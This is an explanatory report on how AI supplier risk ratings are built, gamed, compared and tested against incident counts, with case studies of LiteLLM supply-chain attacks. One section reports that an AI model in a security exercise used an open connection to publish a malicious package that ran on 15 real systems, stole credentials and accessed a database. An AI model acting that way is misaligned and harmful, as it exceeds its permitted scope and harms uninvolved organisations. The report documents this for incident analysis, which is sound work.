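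This is a reasonable way to find models that did unusually badly, but it doesn't show that a model scoring 76 is safe enough or that one scoring 74 isn't. If every model on the market were easy to attack, the scores could still form two clusters. To justify 75 as a safety threshold, RiskRubric would need evidence that models above it cause fewer incidents. Until then, the retailer would do better to set requirements for the risks it faces, such as a maximum success rate for prompt injections against its own assistant.

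A threshold also needs a margin for random variation. If a model's score averages 76 with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 37% of test runs will put it below 75. That standard deviation is hypothetical, but RiskRubric should be able to supply a real one because it scores each model daily, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025). A downloaded model's files don't change at a fixed commit, so if the tests also stay the same, most of the variation in its score over a month should be noise. Publishing the standard deviation of those scores would take almost no extra work.

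Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, announced a second version of the method in June that also covers AI agents and the servers that connect models to tools. The new version drops the reputation pillar, which mixed up a supplier's track record with a model's behaviour, and adds "excessive agency", which covers whether a system stays within its assigned scope.

| Pillar | Old weight | New weight | Example model |
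|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 60 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 85 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 80 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 80 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 75 |
| Reputation | 5% | – | 90 |
| Excessive agency | – | 16% | 50 |
| Total | | | 77.75 old, 72 new |

The hypothetical model in the last column passes a threshold of 75 under the old weights and fails under the new ones, although the model itself hasn't changed. The 2025 distribution therefore can't show where 75 would fall among scores from the second version, so buyers who adopted that threshold need to reconsider it.

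The new version allows several companies to run the tests, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. They have to keep the raw results, state which version of the method they use and produce scores that stay stable "within reasonable bounds" when they repeat a test, though the announcement doesn't define those bounds. The announcement also describes a confidence index that depends on how many companies contributed to a score. The number of companies is the wrong measure if their scores disagree, because scores of 60, 75 and 90 should inspire much less confidence than three scores of 75. The Cloud Security Alliance planned to open the new platform in the third quarter of 2026.

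Other raters are revising their methods too. Snyk's *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo* (2026) announced a rebuilt score from 0 to 1,000 that combines how often attacks succeed with how much damage they could do. Snyk's score is meant to rise with risk, while RiskRubric's falls, so a buyer who uses both has to keep track of which way each scale runs.

### Why rival ratings disagree

RiskRubric and Snyk score models, while the AI Safety Index and SaferAI score companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the index doesn't certify how safely any one model performs in use. It therefore makes sense to compare the two company ratings with each other, since they have five companies in common.

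| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Its grade for safety frameworks | SaferAI's 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | 16% |

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its current scores may differ from the figures used here. In these figures, the two overall scores have a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. This is encouraging but weak evidence. With only five companies, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.99. The ratings also aren't independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety-frameworks grade.

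The raters disagree mainly over Google DeepMind and Meta. This may be because they differ in what they measure, how they measure it or how they weight it, and there are signs of all three.

SaferAI scores only the commitments in a company's framework, while the index also covers areas such as safety research, whistleblowing policies and lawsuits over harm to users. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, whereas Google DeepMind used more discretionary language, such as promising updates "if deemed necessary". They also warn that their criteria reward companies for having a process, regardless of its quality.

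The raters seem to measure differently even when they look at the same thing. On safety frameworks alone, the Future of Life Institute's experts graded Google DeepMind above Meta. Both companies had published new frameworks since SaferAI's paper, but the experts had also put Google DeepMind ahead in the institute's December 2025 edition, by C+ to D+.

Changing the weights could also reverse SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions 25% of the weight. Google DeepMind outscores Meta on one of them, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. It would rank above Meta if risk treatment had more than about 34% of the weight and the other dimensions shared the rest equally.

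Investors have had the same trouble with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings and found that pairwise correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. They then matched the agencies' indicators to a common set of categories to find out why the ratings differed.

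| Source of disagreement | ESG example | Share of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | Two agencies agree on the facts but value them differently | 6% |

They also found that an agency's overall view of a company seemed to colour its scores in individual categories, much like a halo effect.

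The shares may differ for AI suppliers, but the ESG result is a good reason not to start with the weights. Weights can determine which of two closely rated suppliers ranks higher, as they did with suppliers A and B, but they explained little of the overall disagreement between ESG ratings. A buyer with two conflicting ratings can first remove the items that only one rater covers, then apply the same weights to both. Any remaining gap comes from measurement, and the buyer can ask both raters for their evidence on the items they share.

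Disagreement over scope isn't necessarily a fault. The retailer might want one rating of a developer's governance and another of its model's resistance to attack, and the two need not match. Disagreement over measurement is more worrying, because at least one rater may be wrong about the facts.

### Four ways to game a score

Suppliers can have an honest reason to study a rating, which is to learn what to improve. They game it when they raise the score without reducing the risk or improving the evidence the score is supposed to reflect.

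| Tactic | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filling fields without improving controls | Check a random sample of answers against evidence | Skilled staff time, and access that the supplier may refuse |
| Choosing a narrow audit scope | Specify the scope in the contract and give no credit outside it | More expensive audits, which small suppliers may not afford |
| Tuning a model to known tests | Keep some tests private and replace them regularly | New tests, and results that suppliers can't easily check |
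| Buying popularity | Leave popularity out of the security score | Losing a cheap, weak signal about unknown models |

A fairly small sample can catch false answers. If a supplier has filled in 20 fields and five are false, a rater who checks four at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one false answer, and checking eight raises the chance to 95%. A rater who finds one should check the rest. The sample has to be random, and the supplier shouldn't know in advance which fields the rater will choose.

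Listing the claims to check before reading any audit report also helps keep an audit's narrow scope from limiting the assessment. A small supplier that can't afford a full audit could let the retailer inspect the most important records directly.

Tuning to known tests is harder to spot. A developer can train its model to refuse the exact attacks in a public test while leaving it vulnerable to slightly different ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A rater can also compare a model's results on public and private tests of similar difficulty. If the model resists 95% of the public attacks but only 70% of 200 private ones, the gap is very unlikely to be luck, because the margin of error on the private result is about 6 points either way.

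Keeping tests secret makes a rating less repeatable, though, because outsiders can't rerun tests they can't see. The tests may also not stay secret, because testing a hosted model sends the questions to its developer's computers, where the developer could record them. A good compromise is to publish each set of private tests when a new set replaces it, and to let an independent reviewer inspect the current set.

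Popularity is probably the easiest signal to fake, because a script can download the same file thousands of times. Under criteria like Endor Labs', this could improve a malicious model's score. A rater can instead measure popularity by counting only the projects it has confirmed use the model, but this takes longer and will miss private projects.

### Conflicts of interest and corrections

Raters can have reasons to favour a supplier or a method. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the independence of third parties that test AI models, and the same doubts apply to those that score the models.

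SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, and then ranked it third of 12, with a score of 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so a sceptic can check whether they were generous to G42. It would have been better still if someone outside SaferAI had scored G42 independently.

Tumeryk helped design the RiskRubric method that it now applies. SecurityBrief reported that its chief executive, Rohit Valia, co-wrote the concept paper for the second version and that the company helped develop the scoring. Tumeryk also has its own AI Trust Score. People who build tests are often the best qualified to write the rules, but they may favour rules that suit their product. RiskRubric's new terms require a testing company to disclose when it scores its own products or those of an affiliate. Like auditors, raters should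 also disclose which suppliers pay them.

A nonprofit rater can also have interests. One of the AI Safety Index's ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Both may be relevant to a company's attitude to extreme risks, but not to the security of the retailer's assistant. A buyer can ignore such indicators only if the rater publishes them separately. The buyer can't subtract their effect from the grade, because the experts weight the indicators at their own discretion.

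Suppliers also need a way to correct mistakes. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017) states that rated organisations should be able to challenge a rating and supply corrected data, and that a commercial agreement with the rater shouldn't directly affect the result. For the retailer, a fair process might give a supplier ten working days to see the evidence behind its score and reply. The supplier could dispute facts, such as a signature the rater overlooked, but not the weights. The rater would publish each change and the reason for it.

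Corrections can bias a score, because suppliers rarely report mistakes in their favour. Suppose a rater makes ten errors among 100 one-point items, five too harsh and five too generous, so the errors cancel and the total is right. If the supplier gets only the five harsh ones corrected, its score will be five points too high. To limit this, the rater can recheck a random sample of the items the supplier didn't dispute and accept corrections from outsiders, including competitors, if they provide evidence. Serious errors shouldn't wait for the full reply period. If a rater has wrongly reported malicious code in Larkfield's model, it should mark the finding as disputed the same day, since buyers may already be removing the model.

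## Counting AI supply-chain incidents

To find out whether suppliers with poor scores cause more harm, a rater has to count incidents. Two people counting incidents from the same year can reach very different totals because they define an incident differently or see different records.

Here, an AI supply-chain incident is an event in which a compromised or mishandled outside component harmed an organisation that relied on it. Harm includes outages, theft of data or passwords, and an attacker's code running on the organisation's computers.

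### What to count, and what to leave out

| Event | Example with Larkfield's model | Count it as an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A library that loads the model has a flaw that nobody has exploited | No |
| Malicious upload | An attacker publishes a copy of the model with malicious code in it | Not until someone runs it |
| Near miss | The retailer downloads the copy, but a hash check stops it from loading | No, but keep a separate tally |
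| Harmful model output | The assistant invents a returns policy | Only if tampering or a supplier's mistake caused it |
| Incident | The copy runs and sends the retailer's passwords to the attacker | Yes |

Every language model sometimes fabricates information, so in a count of all harmful outputs, fabrications would far outnumber the tampering and supplier failures that a supply-chain score is meant to reflect.

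The same attack can belong in different rows for different companies. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of over 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, the main public repositories for JavaScript and Python software. One of the PyPI packages was Mistral AI's Python library. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack, LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway that connects programs to many companies' models, never installs that library. A company that ran the malicious version had an incident, but LiteLLM had neither an incident nor a near miss, because its controls had nothing to stop.

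The rater also has to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. One case included four runs against the same target, making seven runs in total. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, has a separate record for each case, and *Incident 1628* (2026) alone has 16 reports attached. A rater could therefore count four cases, seven runs or dozens of reports. The rater could even count a single incident, because the same partner built all four tests and a misconfiguration connected each to the internet.

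The best unit for counting incidents is probably the cause, such as one stolen key or one bad release, with the number of affected organisations recorded in a separate field.

### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a rater watches 2,000 deployments for six months each and finds four incidents. That is 1,000 deployment-years, so the rate per deployment is 0.4% a year. If all four incidents came from one supplier, the rate for that supplier is eight incidents a year.

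| Denominator | What the rate describes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | How often a supplier has an incident | It treats a developer with ten customers like one with ten million |
| Model or software versions | How often a release is bad | A supplier can halve its rate by releasing twice as often |
| Downloads | What share of downloads were of a bad file | Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and hosted models have no downloads |
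| Deployments | How often a system like the buyer's comes to harm | Nobody has a full list, and private systems are invisible from outside |

Deployments are the best denominator for the retailer's own risk, but they are the hardest to count. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz that found roughly 3,000 LiteLLM deployments reachable from the internet. Of these, 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. That percentage is a hazard rate among visible deployments, not an incident rate, and it excludes deployments behind company firewalls.

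Counting downloads gives a very different result. When attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM in October 2026, users and automated systems downloaded it about 49,000 times, by Wiz's count. Martin (2026) wrote in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attack was believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. The number of affected organisations could be far smaller, because one company's build server may download a package dozens of times a day.

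A shared cause also makes an incident rate look more certain than it is. If one malicious release harms 40 of 2,000 deployments, the incident rate is 2%, but the rater has observed only one attack, which is very little evidence about how often such attacks happen.

Counting incidents by supplier requires deciding which supplier was responsible for each one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 1,130 AIID incidents up to December 2024 and linked 320 of them to 47 AI vendors, an average of 6.8 each. Without figures for how many people use each vendor's products, ranking vendors by incident count would mostly rank them by size. The AIID's labels also need checking. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites an incident in which hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, and the AIID lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta.

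### What the databases capture

The AIID's editors collect public reports and group them into incidents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), they accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so near misses and unproven allegations count. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports as of March 2026. The total has probably grown considerably since then, because record 1628 dates from August, although record numbers are only a rough guide to the total.

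The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is more automated. It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles about the same event into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. A rater who wants only incidents has to filter out the hazards. The monitor also tends to pick up composite stories, such as a feature article that covers several cases.

*Whose Risks Count?* combined the two databases with AIAAIC, a hand-curated collection of incidents and controversies, and merged duplicate records before comparing 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures. It dates each incident by when the harm began if the records show this, and otherwise uses the database's date. Anthropic didn't disclose when the case in *Incident 1628* happened, for example, so the AIID uses 30 July 2026, the day of the announcement. A chart of incidents by month would probably put it in the wrong month.

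All three collections depend on news coverage, so a poisoned dataset that a company quietly replaces will not appear in any of them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which studied 9,705 articles from these collections, describes its findings as applying to "media-visible" cases.

A rater can estimate how much two databases miss by looking at their overlap. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one database lists 30 supply-chain incidents, another lists 40, and 20 appear in both. The estimated total is

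30 × 40 / 20 = 60.

The databases contain 50 distinct incidents, so about ten are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the two databases were compiled independently. If both draw on the same newspapers, they will overlap more than independent databases would, and the estimate will be too low.

The AIID and its taxonomies don't provide a ready count of supply-chain incidents. The database hosts several classification schemes, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 AIID incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Seven (5%) were supply-chain incidents, compared with 81 cases of misuse and 36 of unreliable outputs. Reclassifying three borderline cases could lower the share to 3% or raise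 it to 7.5%. The true share could also be higher, because a company can hide a compromised component more easily than a chatbot's public error.

A better database would require the relevant fields for every record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) does this for AI agents by assigning each in-scope record to at least one failure mechanism from an OWASP list. A supply-chain database could require each record to list the component, its version, how the attacker or fault reached it, and who was harmed.

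Vulnerability databases already have some of this structure. They give each known software flaw an identifier and usually list the affected and fixed versions. But they record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, and they mostly cover ordinary software. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, has a category called "supply chain compromise", but an entry there doesn't necessarily mean anyone was harmed.

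Mandatory reports could fill part of the gap. The EU AI Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the third draft of the accompanying Code of Practice also committed signatories to giving authorities the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. A supply-chain count needs those details, and news stories usually lack them. But raters can't use reports that only the authorities see, and the duty wouldn't apply to a small developer like Larkfield.

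### LLMSCBench and the missing database for models

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* shows how hard it is to count problems without such a database. The researchers built a dataset, LLMSCBench, from 3,859 Hugging Face applications as they stood on 18 July 2025, and traced the models, datasets and libraries behind them.

Libraries were the easiest part to check because the researchers could match names and versions against public vulnerability databases. They found 1,229 known flaws, of which 207 were critical and 77 had no fix. About 49% of the applications depended on a library with a known flaw, though some may never call the flawed code.

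For applications, models and datasets, the researchers had to search users' complaints. They chose 13 types of risk, such as "privacy", "toxicity" and "malicious actors", and used them as keywords. They searched Hugging Face discussions about all three kinds of component and GitHub issues about applications and models. Three researchers then read each result independently and discussed any disagreements.

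| Component | Candidates | Validated issues | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 459 | 50 | 10.9% |
| Models | 3,919 | 325 | 8.3% |
| Datasets | 29 | 18 | 62.1% |
| Total | 4,407 | 393 | 8.9% |

Without the manual check, the keyword count would have been about 11 times too high. The search could also miss real problems that users describe without any of the 13 terms, such as "this file emptied my account."

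Most of the validated issues still aren't incidents in the sense used here. Ten of the 18 dataset issues were loading problems, such as files that software couldn't parse or that used too much memory. One issue classified as a hallucination was a Llama model that sometimes returned an empty reply. The closest to an incident was in HuggingChat, a chat application, where a new user found four conversations from other people in their account, though the researchers acknowledge that these may have been leftover test data.

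The researchers want a structured risk database for models and datasets, similar to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard catalogue of software flaws. This is sensible because the retailer could then check the exact commit of its embedding model against a list, as it already can for a library, instead of reading through forum posts. Each entry should also state whether models fine-tuned from the affected one inherit the problem. But a catalogue of flaws would list hazards, so it would need links to separate incident records before anyone could calculate an incident rate.

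### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM suffered two supply-chain attacks in 2026. Provenance evidence could have exposed the one in March but probably not the one in October.

In March, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM suspected in its *Security Update* that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's account with credentials stolen through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM used. The attack led LiteLLM to pause all releases for a week, and Strike Graph, which sells compliance software, connects it with a breach at the AI company Mercor.

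Willison (2026) noticed that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub, where LiteLLM publishes its code. A buyer who checked GitHub before installing could have stopped the attack. A missing release isn't conclusive, since an honest developer might forget to post one, but it would have justified a delay.

LiteLLM's audit evidence contained no such warning. The company advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification, and TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that the startup Delve had handled the work. A rater who awarded points for the certificates would have raised LiteLLM's score shortly before the attack. LiteLLM later announced it would seek recertification through another company, Vanta, with independent auditors.

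LiteLLM then improved its controls considerably. Its *v1.83.0* release notes describe a forensic review by the security firms Mandiant and Veria Labs and a release pipeline built from scratch. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated testing, separate repositories for checking and releasing code, and signed images (the packaged copies that many companies run).

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the key, but they never did. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to gain control of the company's code repositories. On 21 October, LiteLLM's official pipeline built, signed and published a malicious release. Releases normally needed approval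 from a device locked in the office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster.

The release stayed on PyPI for about two hours. It stole passwords and access keys, and within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Martin reported on 26 October that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. A database that requires a named victim would not yet have counted this as an incident, although the use of stolen credentials is good evidence that somebody had been harmed.

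The files would have passed a signature check because the official pipeline had signed them. A record of the code's source might have revealed that the attacker had pointed the pipeline at a different repository, but only if a buyer had compared it with the records of earlier releases. The review after the March attack ended before May, so it couldn't have caught the exposed key. An auditor who later checked whether staff had revoked every exposed key would have found it. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces a newer report, and buyers should check whether that report covers May to October and how the auditor tested the handling of exposed keys.

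### A malicious model with no known victim

The remote-control model that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face shows why uploads and incidents need separate counts. Its 108 downloads don't show how many people loaded the file or what the attacker did next. It should therefore count as a malicious upload until someone finds a computer that ran it.

Provenance evidence would probably not have singled out the malicious model, because most models on the hub have incomplete records and the attacker could have signed the file. Audits don't help much either, because hardly anyone pays to audit a newly uploaded free model. To detect the problem, someone had to examine the file or run it in isolation.

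### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

In the most unusual case, the attacker was an AI model. Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise built by the evaluation company Irregular, with a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The model took credentials from the scanner and used them to access one of the company's databases.

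For the organisations that ran the package, this was a supply-chain incident with an unknown supplier. It doesn't mean Claude's customers received a compromised component. A rater who counts incidents by supplier should probably record it against Anthropic's and Irregular's testing practices, but not against the integrity of the hosted model.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and had no solution within the permitted scope. An outside check of whether the test environment was isolated could have revealed the misconfiguration, which a complete record of the model's training data would not have shown. Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

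The package's provenance might have warned an ordinary buyer, because the package was new and came from an account with no history. It would have been less useful to the security company, whose scanner may well run unfamiliar packages to see what they do.

### How careful suppliers come to look worse

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as severe. A developer that did not keep and search its transcripts would have found no incidents to disclose.

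The number of incidents that the public hears about is

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the order can reverse.

| | Careful supplier | Careless supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 4 | 10 |
| Share detected | 75% | 20% |
| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 3 | 1 |

The careful supplier appears three times as bad, although it had fewer than half as many incidents.

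Vulnerability counts have the same problem. After the March attack, LiteLLM paid for an audit of its gateway and launched a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. It then published several security advisories, including one for a critical flaw that affected only customers who had turned on a particular login feature. Its vulnerability count rose partly because more people were looking for flaws. The company now also gives customers fixes for the most severe flaws before disclosing those flaws publicly. This gives customers time to update, but a public count on any given day may omit the worst flaws.

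Counting incident posts can penalise openness, because a supplier that never writes about its outages and bugs would score better. LiteLLM has 17 blog posts tagged as incident reports. Three concern the October attack, and another explains that the attack on Mistral's library didn't affect LiteLLM. Most of the others describe outages and software errors, including a 20-minute fault that affected cost tracking for some newer models.

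A rater can reduce this bias by recording who found each incident and how. Counts of incidents found by customers, police or public repository operators depend less on the supplier's honesty, so they allow a fairer comparison, although attackers and researchers focus more on popular products. If a supplier's count jumps just after it starts an audit or a bug bounty, the rater should treat the increase as a change in detection until there is evidence that the supplier's security has declined.

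Raters shouldn't deduct points for near misses that suppliers report themselves, or suppliers will stop reporting them. Confirmed harm must still lower the score, no matter who disclosed it. For a supplier with no known incidents, the rater should enter "none found" along with who looked, which records they searched and for what period.

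## Testing whether scores predict incidents

If a supply-chain score measures risk, suppliers with worse scores should have more incidents. Raters can test this by recording their scores and then counting each supplier's later incidents. Researchers and insurers have run such tests on ordinary cybersecurity ratings, with mixed results, but apparently nobody has run one on scores for AI suppliers.

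### Designing a fair test

Thirty retailers might pool their ratings of 600 AI suppliers on 1 January 2027 and compare them with recorded incidents a year later. They should first save a dated copy of every score and the rules that produced it. Scores change as news arrives, so a score looked up after an incident may already reflect it. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) follows one software flaw whose forecast chance of attack was 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% after 30 days. A test that used the later figure would overstate how well the forecast predicted an attack in the first week.

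Retraining causes a similar problem. According to ISS STOXX's *Cyber Risk Score Methodology and Research Process*, the company retrains its score every year on the latest known breaches. If it then tested the new score on those breaches, the test would mostly measure how well the score fits its training data.

The retailers also need to write down in advance what counts as an incident and which records they will search. Otherwise, the rater can pick whichever outcome makes the score look best. In *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings’ Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*, Campanelli announced on behalf of the rating firm Bitsight that outside research supported its ratings. But that research compared security measurements with botnet infections rather than breaches. In a botnet infection, attackers control a computer remotely, which can lead to a breach.

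Every supplier on the January list should stay in the test, including those that close, merge or lose the retailers' business. Otherwise the test will leave out some of the worst cases. Whoever decides whether an event was an incident shouldn't know the supplier's score.

At the end of the year, the retailers can measure discrimination, which is how well the score ranks suppliers that had incidents above those that didn't. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen supplier with an incident had a worse score than a randomly chosen supplier without one. Random guessing gets 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gets 100%. If the score gives probabilities, the retailers can also measure calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match the observed frequencies.

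The score then has to improve on predictions from facts that cost almost nothing to collect, such as a supplier's number of employees, its sector and its past incidents. The retailers can build one model from these facts alone and another that adds the score, then compare the two on suppliers left out of both models' training data. If the AUC hardly changes, the retailers are paying for a score that adds little predictive value beyond these facts.

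### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A score can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration. In this invented example, a rater sorts 1,000 suppliers into three bands and predicts the chance of an incident for each band.

| Band | Suppliers | Predicted chance | Predicted incidents | Actual incidents | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 30% | 60 | 12 | 6% |
| Medium risk | 300 | 10% | 30 | 6 | 2% |
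| Low risk | 500 | 2% | 10 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 100 | 20 | 2% |

Pairing each of the 20 suppliers that had incidents with each of the 980 that did not gives 19,600 pairs. The bands rank 15,000 of these correctly, counting each tie as half, so the AUC is about 77%. That is a respectable ranking, but every probability is five times too high. Dividing each by five would fix the calibration and leave the AUC unchanged. If a rater instead gave all 1,000 suppliers a 2% chance, the total would be right, but the buyer could not use the scores to choose between suppliers.

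*Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) presents a model that uses the technologies on an organisation's website to estimate the chance that the organisation has had a cyber incident. The model was trained on about 5,700 websites, about 31% of which belonged to organisations with incidents. Its probabilities matched the frequencies in that sample very closely, but incidents are much rarer among ordinary companies. If the true rate were 2.35%, the yearly figure in an insurance study by Marsh McLennan, the model's predicted odds would be about 18 times too high. A prediction of 50% would then mean a chance of about 5%, assuming the sample was otherwise typical.

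### No published test for AI suppliers

No published study appears to link an AI provenance, audit or supply-chain score to later incidents. The scores may have some predictive value, but until someone measures it, a buyer can't translate a completeness score of 60 or an AI Assurance Level into a probability of harm.

The nearest result comes from *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), whose model scores the severity of threats to AI systems. In 87 cases from the AI Incident Database, the severity scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with what the incidents cost, where 1 would mean the same order. This is moderately encouraging for ranking threats, but the model scores kinds of attack, not suppliers, and the cases included no incident-free group for comparison. The paper also reports an overlap of 0.78 between the ten cases with the highest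 severity scores and the ten that cost the most. Two lists of ten can only overlap by a whole number of tenths, so this figure may be an average over several runs.

*AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026) proposes ratings of how well software companies would withstand competition and change from AI, and acknowledges that nobody has validated them empirically. It recommends rating companies first from public information and then again with internal evidence, to find out which judgements outsiders can make reliably. It also recommends following the companies over time to check whether high-confidence ratings change less than others. AI supply-chain raters could do the same.

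### Tests of ordinary cybersecurity ratings

The strongest evidence for ratings based on outside scans is probably *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, an October 2022 study by Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consulting group. Bitsight supplied data on 365,000 organisations and announced the study as an analysis of all of them, but Marsh McLennan could use only the 12,000 that had also bought cyber insurance through it. These provided almost 16,000 company-years (one company observed for one year), with an incident rate of 2.35%, or roughly 375 incidents.

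For 2018 to 2021, Marsh McLennan took each company's rating at the start of a year and then counted the malicious attacks that led to an insurance notice or claim, which was an important strength of the design.

| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

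The study gives these ratios but not the underlying rates. The top band has the lowest rate, so its rate can't be above the average of 2.35%, and the bottom band's can't be much above 11%. Even companies with the worst ratings therefore had no recorded incident in at least 88% of their years. Bitsight also cites a study by Verisk, an insurance data company, that put the probability of a breach below 1% for ratings of 700 or more and at nearly 3% for ratings below 500.

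Marsh McLennan describes no adjustment for company size or sector, so differences in these may explain some of the 4.8-fold difference. The paper names no outside funder. Bitsight owns and sells the ratings, while Marsh McLennan owns the claims data and sells insurance services, so both gain if the ratings work. However, Marsh McLennan ran the analysis without letting Bitsight see the claims, which made it harder for Bitsight to influence the result.

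Fourteen measures correlated with incidents, and the overall rating was only the fifth-best predictor among them. The best was how promptly a company patches known flaws. Bitsight's weights evidently weren't the best for predicting claims. Bitsight sensibly planned to use the study when revising them, but the revised rating will need to be tested on new incidents.

The evidence from ISS on its own cyber risk score is harder to use. Mishra, in *Managing Cyber Risk*, summarises an ISS study of 2,928 companies in the Russell 3000, an index of American public companies. Over two years, 310 of them reported a total of 693 incidents, a third of which involved a supplier or other third party. Companies with incidents had "significantly lower" scores, but Mishra doesn't give the size of the difference or say whether the scores predated the incidents. ISS trains the score on reported incidents and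 includes company size and sector in it. ISS also sells the score, although the incidents in its study came mainly from public databases in 32 US states.

ISS also advertises that companies scoring 300 are 32 times as likely to have a significant breach as those scoring 850, the top of its scale. Hardly any large company scores 300. In the Russell 3000 study, the average was 698 and the standard deviation 86, so 300 is more than four standard deviations below average. A more useful comparison for a buyer is between companies one standard deviation below and one above the average. If the odds of a breach change evenly along the scale, the lower-scoring company would have about three times the odds of the higher-scoring one.

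### How much simple predictors explain

*Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022) includes the comparison missing from the Marsh McLennan and ISS studies. The MIT researchers combined Bitsight's scores with breach records for 38,345 companies in health care, retail, and oil and gas, 3.29% of which had a breach over three years. Sarabi and colleagues made a similar comparison using two sets of incidents, one from a public database of security incidents and one from public reports of ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment.

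| Incidents | AUC from simple predictors | AUC after adding security or technology data |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in three sectors (Hu and colleagues) | 76.5%, from size and sector | 77.8% |
| Public incident database (Sarabi and colleagues) | 90.7%, from sector | 94.9% |
| Ransomware reports (Sarabi and colleagues) | 80.6%, from sector | 89.5% |

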